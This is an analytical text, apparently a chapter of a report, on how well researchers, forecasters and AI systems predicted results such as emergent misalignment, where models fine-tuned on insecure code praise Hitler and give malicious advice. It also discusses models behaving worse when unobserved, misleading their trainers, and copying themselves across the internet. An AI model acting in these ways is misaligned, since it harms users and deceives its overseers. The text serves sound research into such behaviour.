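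### Why a long list makes everything look unlikely

Any specific outcome tends to look improbable when there are many alternatives. If exactly one of 20 listed outcomes will occur, their probabilities must average 5%. A respondent who considers them all equally likely may honestly call whichever one occurs surprising, even though she thought no other outcome was more likely.

In *Nature*'s peer review file for *Training LLMs on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, the later version of the team's paper, one referee notes that the finding is only one of very many possible results about which training data leads to which behavior. The referee still found the jump from insecure code to hatred of humans very surprising because the two seem so different.

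High ratings for the real results are hard to interpret without the ratings for the decoys. For example, the real results might average 4.3 on a scale from 1 (fully expected) to 5 (very surprising). If the decoys average 4.2, the respondents doubted nearly everything on the list and found the real results about as surprising as the rest. If the decoys average 2.6, the respondents expected something different from what happened. Evans's summary fits both cases, although he said that Hitler and the hostility to humans stood out, so the ratings varied at least among the real results.

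One way to compare them is to pair every real result with every decoy and count how often a respondent rated the real one as more surprising. A figure near 50% would mean that she could not tell them apart. At 90%, her expectations would have been mostly wrong, and at 10% she would have foreseen much of what was found.

This calculation requires decoys that are known to be false. The team could check a decoy that described a different outcome of an experiment it had run. But Evans said the list also included other experiments, and the results of any that nobody had run were unknown. Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. With these datasets, a mid-sized model gave misaligned answers to general questions 18 to 39% of the time. If the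 team had listed "bad medical advice makes a model broadly malicious" as a decoy, that claim would have turned out to be true within months.

### Who answered, and what their ratings measure

Evans presented the survey as a test of whether AI safety researchers could have predicted the results. He didn't say how the team chose the respondents or how many people declined to take part. A group that studies how chatbots take on characters might have given lower surprise ratings than a group that studies software security. Respondents who knew that Evans's team looks for strange generalization might have found strange items easier to believe, and so been less surprised by the real results.

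The number of respondents is unknown, so the survey can't rule out that a sizable minority of researchers expected the result. If ten randomly chosen researchers all call a result surprising, up to about 26% of the wider group could still have expected it, at the 95% confidence level. With thirty respondents, the limit falls to about 10%.

The ratings also don't show how large an effect each respondent had in mind. Someone who read "the model becomes misaligned" may have pictured a model that is always malicious. In a 2026 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, Evans stressed that the model did not switch from fully aligned to fully misaligned.

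A commenter on *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* noted that on the preregistered questions, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 5.7% of the time, hardly more than the jailbroken model's 5.2%. In his view, the original experiment showed only weak misalignment outside the subject of its training data. Turner and Soligo's side replied that the disagreement seemed to be about definitions, particularly what counts as "broad". A survey item that used this word would have had the same problem, because respondents who defined it differently would have been rating different results.

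The survey collected ratings instead of probabilities, so nobody can calculate a Brier score or log loss for the respondents. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) uses the Brier score to evaluate forecasts of misbehavior across 426 combinations of a model, a training dataset and a type of misbehavior.

### The dispute over whether people had expected it

Several people said the paper's result was no surprise. One argued on Twitter that broader misalignment was a fairly straightforward consequence of deliberately training the model to undermine human interests in a narrow area. Evans replied that researchers who did not know the results had not expected them. The critic said he could understand that but disagreed with those researchers.

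This is close to the seminar scene that DellaVigna described, except that the speaker had a survey. The survey showed that the result was not obvious to everyone who worked on such questions, though it did not prove that this critic would have been surprised, since he hadn't taken part.

If only the model's coding had changed, people could have called that obvious too, because all the training examples were about code. Evans told 80,000 Hours that neural networks can learn very specific behaviors, almost by memorizing them, and that he can't fully explain why this model didn't.

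Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for years that advanced AI could kill everyone, wrote that he would not have predicted that a model trained on insecure code would express admiration for Hitler. His general pessimism about AI evidently did not lead him to expect this particular result.

A Nature referee raised a similar objection based on earlier research. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses harmful requests. In the second round of review, the referee argued that it was therefore unsurprising that a narrow dataset could make a model unlearn refusal in general, and that this severely limited the emergent misalignment paper's claim to novelty. In the first round, the same referee had called the paper's observations original but of questionable significance.

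The authors answered that emergent misalignment is a different phenomenon from unlearning refusal, and the experiment supports them. Someone forecasting from the refusal research would most naturally have predicted a model that helps people make napalm. The insecure-code model refused to do that when Betley and Sztyber asked, and it mostly refused other harmful requests in later tests. But it recommended sleeping pills to someone who was bored, which a loss of refusal doesn't imply.

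Others claimed only to have expected something similar. One commenter said he had predicted the result and was still surprised by it. He had earlier predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would disturb others in unpredictable ways. In a later forum discussion, another participant wrote that he had always expected training to generalize in all sorts of crazy ways, and that he would have predicted something like emergent misalignment five years earlier. His examples included a model that cares about some moral principle nobody understands. Another participant objected that the real models had been much less alien than that and had behaved like cartoon villains.

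### How much a vague prediction earns

Whether these people deserve credit depends on the probabilities their views implied for this experiment. Suppose training on insecure code could change a model's behavior outside programming in 30 strange ways, including broad malice, and anyone without a more specific theory would have thought them all equally likely beforehand. The table compares three invented forecasters.

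| Forecaster | Chance of broad malice | Chance of another strange change | Chance of no strange change | Log loss if broad malice occurs | Log loss if no strange change occurs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptic | 0.33% | 9.67% | 90% | 5.7 | 0.1 |
| Expects something strange | 3% | 87% | 10% | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Expects a malicious character | 50% | 10% | 40% | 0.7 | 0.9 |

When the model turns malicious, the forecaster who expected something strange gets a penalty 2.2 lower than the skeptic's. She took a risk, since she would have done much worse than the skeptic if nothing had happened. The forecaster who named the right kind of change gets a penalty lower by a further 2.8. The forecaster who expected only something strange gets no credit for the part of the result that most surprised the survey's respondents, because she considered praise of Hitler no more likely than any of the 29 other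 oddities.

She gets even the smaller reward only if she expects something strange from this experiment. The claim that training will go wrong in some model at some point is much safer. Someone who believes it might still give a strange result only a 10% chance in any single experiment, which matches the skeptic's forecast and earns nothing extra. The people who said afterwards that they had a general expectation of this kind did not say whether they had expected a strange result from this experiment or only from some experiment eventually.

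The forum participant who expected crazy generalization thought the main lesson was that people have very little ability to predict how AI systems will generalize. The survey fits that view well. If he is right, researchers should often be surprised by the details, and sharing his view won't make them much less surprised.

### What the survey establishes

In the interview that Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded for 80,000 Hours on June 30 and July 1, 2026, Evans said that his team had done "a little survey" and that people had not expected the result. The survey is modest evidence, but it shows that not everyone in the field already knew, because some researchers found the real results highly surprising when asked before they could have known the answer.

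Turner, Soligo and colleagues cite the survey as showing that emergent misalignment was highly unexpected, and conclude that researchers' understanding of alignment has an alarming gap. There may well be such a gap, but the survey is weak evidence for it. Its size is unknown, and it covered only one project, whose results the team already knew were odd.

The survey provides even less evidence about psychological theories of model behavior. Evans told Qureshi that he knew of no theory or conceptual argument that had predicted this kind of generalization. He then gave much the same explanation as Marks and colleagues, that training on insecure code changes the assistant's character. He added that the text models first train on would contain hardly anyone who writes malicious Python but is kind in everything else.

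Evans gave this explanation after seeing the results, though some people had held similar ideas before then. When the paper came out, one of them said that emergent misalignment did not surprise him, because chatbots draw on characters learned from text. But he was still surprised by how far the effect spread from bad code alone, which his theory had not led him to expect.

The comparison models would have made a better test of such a theory. Evans argued at the time that a good explanation should cover most of the paper's findings, including that small changes to the training data seem to prevent the misalignment. Someone who thinks in terms of character should expect training on insecure code to be harmless when a student asks for the code, while someone who thinks bad code damages a model should expect the same harm either way. If respondents had given probabilities for both versions of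 the experiment and explained their reasoning, the team could have compared the two views.

The survey had no question about which theory respondents used. If many of them already thought of the assistant as a character, their surprise counts against that theory's ability to predict this result, but it is not evidence either way if none of them did.

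## Public predictions about model behavior on forums and forecasting platforms, 2023 to 2026

The emergent misalignment paper prompted people to post many predictions on blogs, forums and Twitter about experiments that nobody had yet reported. Researchers later ran some of these experiments. Few of the predictions included a probability. Forecasting platforms require one, but questions about how a model will behave are hard to write for these platforms.

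### How a platform question works

A question on a forecasting platform has a headline, a closing date for forecasts, and resolution criteria, which state what has to happen for the answer to be yes. If the headline is "Will emergent misalignment appear in a base model?", the criteria have to specify the base model, the training data, the test questions, the judge and a threshold, such as misaligned answers at least 5% of the time. They also need a deadline and a source, such as a paper published by the end of the year.

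Metaculus combines forecasters' probabilities into a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. With equal weights, the median of 5%, 10%, 60%, 85% and 90% would be 60%. On Manifold, people trade shares for play money, and the price serves as the combined probability. A trader who thinks a price of 40% is too low buys "yes" shares, which pushes the price up, so people who stake more have more influence. The creator of a Manifold question usually decides how it resolves.

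A forecast about an experiment can also depend on whether anyone runs the experiment before the deadline. Suppose a forecaster gives an 85% chance that a base model would show a particular effect, and a 60% chance that anyone will test it in time. If the question resolves "no" when nobody tests it, she should enter 51%, which readers may mistake for doubt about the effect. The question's author can prevent this by promising to cancel the question if nobody runs the experiment in time.

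### Why behavior questions are hard to resolve

In 2023 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, commissioned *AI safety forecasting questions*, a list of hundreds of questions about the future of AI, many of them meant for forums and forecasting platforms. Most are about topics other than model behavior, such as benchmark scores, computing power, chip factories, regulation and research funding. The few about behavior are mostly about whether a model will ever do some alarming thing, rather than how a particular change will affect a particular model's behavior.

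The list labels its most important questions as either suitable for a forecasting tournament or too difficult to resolve, and describes the boundary as fairly arbitrary. According to the list, Metaculus would probably accept fewer of these questions than Manifold, because Metaculus wants explicit and rigorous questions while Manifold allows almost any question.

One question they considered too difficult was whether an AI would persuade a human to commit a crime to further the AI's own purposes. To resolve it, someone would have to learn of the crime, establish that the AI caused it, and decide what the AI's purposes were. They suggested that a "resolution council", a panel making subjective judgments, could estimate the probability that it had happened, but the platform would then have to accept an answer such as 70% instead of yes or no.

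Another question in the difficult group was how likely the first model trained with some multiple of GPT-4's computing power would be to send unauthorized copies of itself across the internet. The answer depends on how careful the model's developers are. Forecasters could assume a typical level of care, but each would imagine a different one. They could instead average over all possible levels of care, which is better defined but harder to do.

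Questions about reports of model behavior are easier to resolve than questions about the behavior itself, because anyone can check for a report. One question on the list is how often AI labs will catch a model behaving worse because it thinks nobody is observing it, and another is whether any leading lab will report having encountered such a model. The answers to such questions depend partly on how open the labs are. If a lab looks harder for bad behavior, or is more willing to publish what it finds, "yes" becomes more likely even if the models haven't changed.

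Even with a report, people could disagree about what "behaves worse" means. For example, a model might comply with a harmful request when it believes its answer will be used to train it, and refuse when it believes nobody is watching. Such a model is less harmful when unobserved, but it also misleads its trainers. The list leaves such ambiguities to the resolution council.

Fine-tuning experiments avoid much of this trouble because the experimenter chooses the model, the data and the test questions, and a forecaster can know all three before the experiment begins. People who made predictions about emergent misalignment in early 2025 could have specified these details, but they rarely did.

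### An 85% forecast for base models

In *On Emergent Misalignment*, posted at the end of February 2025, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed experiments that might explain emergent misalignment, which had just been reported. One was to repeat the original experiment on a base model. He had discussed the paper with Claude 3.7, then Anthropic's newest model, and reported that its most interesting prediction was an 85% chance that the effect would also appear in a base model. He considered this experiment the top priority because either result would rule out some explanations.

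The team that discovered the effect had not settled the question either. In *Open problems in emergent misalignment*, posted on March 1, two members of the team suggested fine-tuning a base model to test whether post-training somehow causes the effect. They warned that a base model might produce little except code after training on 6,000 examples of Python code.

The warning proved correct. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) report that the base version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B answered every question with code after fine-tuning. They therefore placed their questions inside a task where the model was completing a small Python web application. In this setting, base models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, while those trained on secure code did not. Evans had presented the result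 in a talk on April 23, 2025, and his team announced it more widely in May.

The forecast's Brier loss is (0.85 − 1)² = 0.0225. A skeptic who had said 10% would have scored 0.81.

This is an excellent score, but it is weak evidence of Claude's skill. A forecaster whose 85% predictions come true 85% of the time is only 1.7 times as likely to get a single prediction right as one who says 85% about coin tosses. Mowshowitz chose this prediction from several because it was interesting, and didn't list the others with their probabilities. He also didn't publish the conversation, so nobody can tell whether Claude would have given a similar number if he had asked again.

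The score also depends on what counts as the experiment "working". The base model replied with code when given the original questions in their original form. A strict judge could have counted only those replies and marked the prediction as failed, for a loss of 0.7225.

Even in the web-application format, it was hard to tell what counted as the predicted effect. Betley and colleagues give the example of a web page displaying "join my cult", which a judge could classify as insecure code, emergent misalignment or both. Some models also listed harmless plans for ruling the world alongside a command that deletes a computer's files. To exclude such answers, the researchers accepted only those with a coherence score of at least 95 out of 100, instead of the usual 50. They also checked by hand that the remaining misaligned answers usually contained more than bad code, but they still advise caution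 about the exact rates.

### Do stronger models show stronger effects?

Mowshowitz's post also includes a prediction by Janus, a pseudonymous commentator on language models. Janus expected a weaker model trained in a similar way to show a weaker or shallower effect, and a stronger model of roughly the same kind to show a stronger effect.

The next result from OpenAI's models fitted this prediction. Betley and colleagues report that misaligned answers were nearly absent in weaker recent models, but made up about 20% of answers from GPT-4o and about 50% from the newer GPT-4.1. In mid-2025, Filan asked Evans about the increase. Evans recalled it as something like 20% to 60%, but said he had forgotten the exact number.

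The prediction that weaker models would show less of the effect was easy, though, because the original paper's abstract already said that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the larger Qwen models. Janus had not read the paper yet and may have reached the same view independently. A forecast scored against the public evidence would earn credit mainly for the part about stronger models.

Janus also expected the effects in stronger models to depend less on whether something has good or evil "vibes", because such models would connect the training data with less obvious things. But GPT-4.1 gave plainly evil answers to the same questions more often. The prediction was right about the size of the effect and apparently wrong about its character, although nobody has measured the subtler changes Janus had in mind.

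Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, tested the relationship with model size much more widely. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 models with openly available weights on both secure and insecure code. They repeated the training for the open models with a different random seed (a number that determines the random parts of training, such as the order of the examples). They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as one about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the completions from 0 to 10, with 10 meaning fully aligned.

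The table lists the open models with a statistically significant effect in at least one run. The figures show how many points lower a model scored after training on insecure code than after training on secure code.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Drop, first run | Drop, second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06* | 4.42* |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02* | 1.21* |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 | 2.06* |
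| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 | 2.29* |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 | 1.00* |

*An asterisk marks a statistically significant drop.*

Only two of the 12 open models showed the effect in both runs, and both have more than 200 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. With GPT-4o included, the correlation between size and the average drop was 0.67. That supports Janus, but with 13 models the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.19 to 0.89, and Schreiber and Goldstein say that the largest models drive the correlation. Size is also an imperfect measure of strength. GPT-OSS-120B, a newer model from OpenAI, showed no significant effect, while the smaller and older Llama-3.1-70B showed one in one of the runs.

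A commenter on *Open problems in emergent misalignment* found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers only a third as often as the 32-billion-parameter version. The commenter suggested that smaller models might not recognize insecure code, in which case nothing in the training data would look malicious to them. Bad medical advice is probably easier for small models to recognize. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 models on it, all 12 became significantly misaligned, but the correlation between model size and misalignment rose to 0.90, so the inability to recognize insecure code can't be the whole explanation.

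The same experiments also count against the 85% forecast if it was about base models in general. The table has two runs for each of the two models labeled "Base", and the effect was significant in one run per model. A forecast of 85% for all four runs would have an average Brier loss of 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for a forecast of 50%.

A prediction's outcome can also depend on when training stops. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models throughout training runs of about 40 steps. In the seven runs where misalignment appeared, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-code task by the last copy without significant misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 had no significant misalignment at step 8 in either run, but already wrote insecure code almost as well as it ever would. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate copies OpenAI doesn't release, cutting the learning rate (the size of each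 adjustment) to 3% of the default removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

In Schreiber and Goldstein's models, most of the misalignment appeared after they had nearly learned the code task. This fits poorly with an explanation Evans gave Filan. He suggested that learning to write insecure code drives the misalignment, so misalignment should level off once the model always writes insecure code. Misalignment did stay roughly level in the one experiment in which Evans's team trained for longer. Someone forecasting such an experiment would need to know the length of training and the learning rate as well as the model and the data.

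Mowshowitz agreed with Janus about the next generation of models but expected the effect to peak eventually. He thought a strong enough model would work out that the training was only about code and stay focused on that. None of these results shows such a peak, but the models date from 2024 and 2025, and he didn't say how strong a model would have to be.

### The Waluigi thesis and its test

Since 2023, forum writers have used the term "Waluigi effect" for the idea that training a model to be good also teaches it what the opposite would be like, which makes the opposite easier to bring out. The name comes from Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's Mario games. When the emergent misalignment paper appeared, the essayist Gwern asked whether it was finally hard evidence of this effect.

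The Waluigi thesis, applied to the paper, is that alignment training itself makes emergent misalignment possible. The commentator Colin Fraser proposed a testable version. He reasoned that OpenAI had trained GPT-4o both to write secure code and not to recommend overdoses, so training it to write insecure code might teach it to do the opposite of everything it had learned. As tests, he suggested repeating the experiment on the purest base model available and training GPT-4o to do things that its earlier training discouraged but that had no evil associations.

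If the effect requires alignment training, a base model should not show it. In his April 2025 talk, Evans said people had wondered whether the Waluigi effect was the explanation, but that it was not, because base models seemed to have the same tendency. Betley and colleagues likewise say their base-model result rules out the popular hypothesis that the effect depends on a developer's particular post-training methods.

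How much this result should change a reader's mind depends on what the thesis predicted. Suppose she thought the thesis and a rival theory equally likely, and that the base-model effect had an 85% chance under the rival. If the effect had only a 5% chance under the thesis, the result should reduce her confidence in the thesis from 50% to about 6%. But under a milder version, in which alignment training strengthens the effect without being necessary for it, the chance might have been 60%, and her confidence in that version should fall only to about 41%. Gwern and Fraser gave no probabilities, so a supporter could easily switch to the milder version after seeing the result.

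The evidence on the milder version is mixed. In the web-application test, the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder gave more misaligned answers than the version with alignment training, contrary to the thesis. Betley and colleagues also cite OpenAI's finding that misalignment was stronger in "helpful-only" models, which were trained to assist users but not to refuse harmful requests. But Schreiber and Goldstein found that DeepSeek-V3.1 dropped by an average of 3.74 points, about twice as much as its base version. They also found that models that started out better aligned tended to drop further, even after allowing for model size. They caution that such models may simply be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

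A defender might also object that no recent base model is really free of alignment training, since the web text it learned from contains many conversations with well-behaved chatbots. Betley's team found some evidence that such a model already has a notion of an assistant. The base models they trained became more misaligned when the training format attributed the insecure code to an "assistant" than to "User_2".

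Fraser's second test has received less attention. Bostock reported in 2025 that training a model on crude but harmless text about excrement could produce misalignment. This experiment is close to the one Fraser proposed, and the result was what he expected, although crude text may have bad associations of its own.

### Contextual role inference

Later in 2025 a forum contributor proposed another theory, contextual role inference, in which models learn during their original training to tell aligned behavior from misaligned behavior. When fine-tuning examples contradict what the model learned, it treats the contradiction as a sign that its trainers want a different stance, and it adopts a matching role in other subjects too. Because the aligned role remains available and competes with the new one, the model misbehaves only some of the time.

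Unlike most explanations of emergent misalignment, this one came with a list of testable predictions. They differ greatly in how much they risk:

- **Misbehavior will appear as a percentage of answers, not in all or none of them.** The original paper had reported this in February, so the prediction earns nothing.
- **Aligned and misaligned modes will have different patterns of internal activity.** OpenAI had already found a "toxic persona" pattern, and the theory's author cited that work as evidence.
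- **Changing those internal patterns will work better than correcting the model's output afterwards.** This would be new. But the author also cites a finding that 120 corrective examples reduced misalignment to 0%, and if further training counts as correction, no method could do better.
- **Models that reason in writing will mention switching roles more often when the contradiction in their training data is more prominent.** Researchers could test this by counting such mentions, but would first need a way to rate prominence.
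- **Misalignment will be more severe when the training data contradicts the model's earlier training more obviously.** This takes the most risk, because another theory might predict no difference or even the reverse.

Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to fit the last prediction. Reckless medical advice contradicts a chatbot's usual behavior more openly than a subtle security hole does, and it produced misalignment in every model they tested, compared with 28% of runs for insecure code. But they attribute the difference to the subject of the test, because many of their test sentences were about safety and harm, which bad medical advice already involves. Separating the two explanations would require two medical datasets that differ only in how blatant the bad advice is. The theory predicts more misalignment from the more blatant dataset, but not how much more.

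The author also gave particular weight to a finding by researchers at Anthropic that telling a model during training that cheating was acceptable stopped it from becoming misaligned in other ways. Contextual role inference explains this well, because permission removes the contradiction. But Schreiber and Goldstein point to evidence that suitable prompts can bring back much of the misbehavior that this kind of instruction suppresses. Those prompts should have brought back little misbehavior if permission had prevented the model from learning the bad role.

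### Forum predictions as data

Forum predictions have advantages over survey responses. People write them without seeing a list of outcomes, from which they could guess the answer, and they usually give their reasons, so a reader can see which theory they based the prediction on.

In early March 2025, the same commenter who compared the two Qwen models argued that an already aligned model learns "do bad things" more easily than the narrower lesson of writing insecure code. From this he derived a prediction about LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged. The add-on's rank limits how complicated a change it can make, and he expected a higher rank to make the model more likely to learn only the narrow lesson. He said he would consider his theory conclusively proven if he could produce broad misalignment with a rank of 1, the lowest possible.

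About three months later, *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reported broad misalignment from a single rank-1 adapter. It also reported the effect in full fine-tuning, which has no rank limit and, under his theory, should have favored the narrow lesson. He was right that rank 1 would be enough, but that doesn't establish his theory. Testing it would require training the same model on the same data at several ranks.

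Other predictions have conditions that make them hard to check. In a forum comment, Johnson predicted that base models would start giving misaligned answers after far fewer training steps than models with alignment training. Evans said in his talk that the gap between insecure-code and secure-code models did appear earlier in base models, though he wasn't sure how robust this was. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no significant misalignment until after step 36, far later than the ordinary version. But Johnson's prediction applied only if both kinds of model ended up equally misaligned, and the two DeepSeek versions did not, so he could reasonably say that nobody has tested it.

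Johnson called another of his predictions "strong" without giving a number. A miss would give a Brier loss of 0.64 if he meant 80%, and 0.90 if he meant 95%. An analyst who fills in the number after seeing the result can make the forecaster look better or worse.

Casual experiments are also a poor way to settle these predictions. One reader of *Open problems in emergent misalignment* trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on the insecure code, asked each question five times and saw no misaligned answers. Someone replied that one of the Qwen models gives misaligned answers only about 5% of the time, so five answers per question might be too few to detect the effect.

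The largest problem is self-selection. People with a striking theory are more likely to post than those who expect nothing to happen, so forum threads contain few forecasts of "no effect". In the discussion of the paper, Janus complained that claims after the fact that the result was obvious outnumbered actual predictions by orders of magnitude. Posts can also change after publication. The post on contextual role inference is an example, because its author rewrote it in November 2025 to include new results that supported the idea, and a reader needs the earlier version to know what he had predicted without them.

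Someone could still turn these threads into usable data by collecting every prediction posted between two dates, including the vague ones. People who did not know the results would then decide what would make each prediction true before looking up what happened. They would have to report how many predictions nobody had tested, since counting only the tested ones would favor popular ideas. Mowshowitz did part of the collecting when he gathered many commentators' reactions in one post, but he was not trying to score their accuracy.

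Asking for probabilities at the time would have been simpler. Nearly eight weeks passed between Mowshowitz's post and Evans's talk. In that time, a question about base models on a forecasting platform could have collected forecasts from Fraser, Janus and anyone else interested, provided it allowed for a model that answered everything in code.

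## How accurately researchers and AI systems predict machine learning experiments, 2025 to 2026

Forum predictions about model behavior are too few, and the people who post them too self-selected, to show how well anyone can predict an experiment. Accuracy is easier to measure for experiments that compare methods, because their results are test scores and the literature contains thousands of such comparisons. In 2025 and 2026, several teams used these results to test researchers and AI systems. In the main test with human forecasters, researchers did about as well as random guessing at picking the better of two methods. The best AI systems beat simple rules but still failed to predict much of what happened.

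### Choosing the better of two research ideas

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked forecasters which of two research ideas had worked better. The ideas might be two ways of jailbreaking a model, or getting it to ignore its safety rules. Forecasters read a description of each idea and a list of the benchmarks, or standard tests, used to compare them. The correct answer was the idea that won on more benchmarks.

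Wen and colleagues took each pair of ideas from a single conference paper, since results from different papers may reflect different set-ups. They dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, and had students check the rest against the original papers.

The human test included 45 pairs about language processing, divided among five topics: long texts, alignment, reasoning, agents and efficiency. Five researchers answered the questions on each topic, and 68% of the researchers had published on their topic. They spent an average of 9.1 minutes on each answer. The majority vote was right on 22 of the 45 pairs (48.9%).

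Wen and colleagues also looked at only the most accurate researcher in each topic. These five were right on 60.0% of the pairs, which Wen and colleagues treat as a ceiling for human performance. But they picked the five using the same 45 pairs. If five people guess on nine pairs by tossing coins, the most accurate of the five will be right on about 69% on average, so 60% is not evidence that any of the researchers had skill.

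The researchers didn't agree much either. Their answers matched their group's majority 75.1% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if five people answered by tossing coins. Averaging helped in DellaVigna and Pope's study because most of the experts had some relevant knowledge, but a majority vote can't add information that the individual answers lack.

The test may understate how well researchers can predict results. Wen and colleagues paid them $50 for finishing their topic, whether or not their predictions were right, and nine minutes is a short time to make a judgment that might commit a team to months of work.

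Wen and colleagues' AI system was right on 29 of the same 45 pairs (64.4%). It combined OpenAI's GPT-4.1, fine-tuned on 6,000 earlier pairs, with a program that searched for relevant papers and summarized them. If the system's mistakes were unrelated to the researchers' mistakes, chance could explain the seven-pair difference between them. The evidence that the system has some skill is much stronger, because it was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 test pairs.

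Fine-tuning made most of the difference. Without it, GPT-4.1 was right on about 52% of pairs even with the search program, and other leading models of the time did about as well. Wen and colleagues scored the models more strictly than the people. They showed each model every pair twice, with the ideas in both orders, and gave no credit if it changed its choice. A model that guessed afresh each time would have scored 25%, so 52% may reflect a little knowledge, although Wen and colleagues call it no better than random guessing.

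### Could the AI systems have known the results?

Language models are trained on much of the public web, including many published findings, so an AI forecaster may be right about an experiment because the result was in its training data. Researchers call this problem contamination. Lehr (2024) found that ChatGPT could simulate known results but had little success predicting highly novel data.

To keep the answers from leaking to GPT-4.1, Wen and colleagues included in every test pair at least one idea published after June 1, 2024, when the model's knowledge ends. Their search program retrieved only papers from before that date. Answers could still leak, because researchers may describe a result in a talk or a post long before the paper appears. But if GPT-4.1 had memorized the answers, its score before fine-tuning should have been higher.

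They also tested the system on 33 pairs involving unpublished ideas. Researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea for an earlier study. The system was right on 21 of the 33 pairs (63.6%). Contamination can't explain that score, but luck might, since random guessing would do at least as well about 8% of the time.

A forecaster could also often be right by always picking the newer idea, because published papers tend to present new methods that beat older ones. Wen and colleagues checked for this shortcut and found that their system was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas didn't make the system favor them, although it did slightly favor longer and more complicated ideas.

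Contamination is a particular problem for well-known findings about behavior. A model trained in 2026 was probably trained on text about emergent misalignment, so its forecast for the insecure-code experiment wouldn't show whether it could have predicted the result. Claude 3.7's forecast for base models doesn't have this problem, because Mowshowitz published it before the result came out.

### Predicting the size of a change

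In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) asked five recent models to predict an experiment's actual score, rather than just choose the better of two ideas. The experiments used eight old contests from Kaggle, a website for data science competitions, with tasks such as identifying dog breeds and estimating New York taxi fares.

For each contest, Bansal and colleagues started with a working program of middling quality. Three of the models then proposed changes to these programs, 288 in total, and wrote the code. Half the time, the instructions asked for a change that looked sensible but would make the score worse, so a forecaster couldn't succeed by always predicting an improvement. Each forecasting model saw the old code, its score, the proposed change and the new code, and predicted the new score. After removing failed runs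 and unusable answers, Bansal and colleagues analyzed 269 of the changes.

They divided each change in score by the standard deviation of the changes in that contest to combine contests with different units. The table shows the five models' results. Its last two columns are rough calculations from the R² and the slope, and assume that the changes and the errors average about zero.

| Model | Right direction | R² (share of variation explained) | Slope of predictions against results | Average actual change when the model predicts 1 | Squared error, if predicting "no change" scores 1 |
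|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78% | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 76% | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| GLM-5.3 | 72% | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K3 | 69% | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.62 | 0.92 |

By this calculation, every model was more accurate than the "no change" rule, which had outperformed the behavioral scientists in Bowen's nudge studies. Opus 5.5's squared error was nearly 50% lower than the rule's, and Kimi K3's was only 8% lower.

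Bansal and colleagues conclude from the slopes that all five models underestimate how much an idea will change the score. They contrast this with social science, where AI forecasts overestimate effects. But the slope of predictions against results is below 1 for any well-calibrated forecaster who can't foresee everything, because the largest changes usually include something unexpected. If the forecaster's predictions are right on average and explain half of the variation in results, the slope will be 0.5.

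Starting from the predictions leads to the opposite conclusion, that the models overestimated improvements. When Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of one standard deviation, the real improvement averaged about 0.8 standard deviations, and for Kimi K3 it averaged about 0.6. Anyone using these forecasts should therefore shrink them, as DellaVigna and Vivalt do with forecasts of social programs.

Accuracy also varied widely between contests. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 in the contest on classifying toxic comments but 0.39 in the one on dog breeds. In one dog-breed experiment, it predicted that a stronger penalty on large weights would lower the score by 1.29 standard deviations, but the score rose by 1.00.

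Each improvement a model proposed was presumably also a prediction that the change would raise the score. Fable 5.1's proposals raised it 88% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 62% and Kimi K3's 52%.

Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of the apparent forecasting error may come from random variation in training. The contests were also old and public, so the models may have been exposed to information about what tends to work in them, even though the ideas were new.

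### How much of the error is noise

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured the part of the forecasting error that no forecaster could avoid. *TasteVal* is a benchmark in which a model or a human expert designs a series of machine learning experiments, and a separate AI system writes the code and runs them. The forecasting test used 1,173 of these experiments from 120 runs on four tasks. For each experiment, the forecasting model read a description of it and the earlier experiments in the same run with their scores, then predicted its score.

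To make the tasks comparable, they divided each error by the average change between consecutive scores earlier in the run. They capped the result at 2 so that a few large errors wouldn't dominate the average. Predicting that the score would equal the last one gave an average error of 0.608, and predicting the best score so far gave 0.561.

Jaffe and Sherburn then repeated 24 of the experiments nine times each with different random seeds. The scores varied enough that a forecaster who knew the true average score of every experiment would still have an error of about 0.211. The lowest achievable error is probably higher, since the AI system may write different code from the same description on another attempt.

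According to Jaffe and Sherburn, models have closed half of the gap between the last-score rule and this minimum. That puts the models' error at about 0.41. The models have closed about 43% of the gap if it is measured from the better of the two simple rules. If the trend continues, Jaffe and Sherburn expect models to close 90% of the original gap around October 2030. The researchers kept the tasks secret to prevent contamination. No people made forecasts in this test, so it doesn't compare models with experts.

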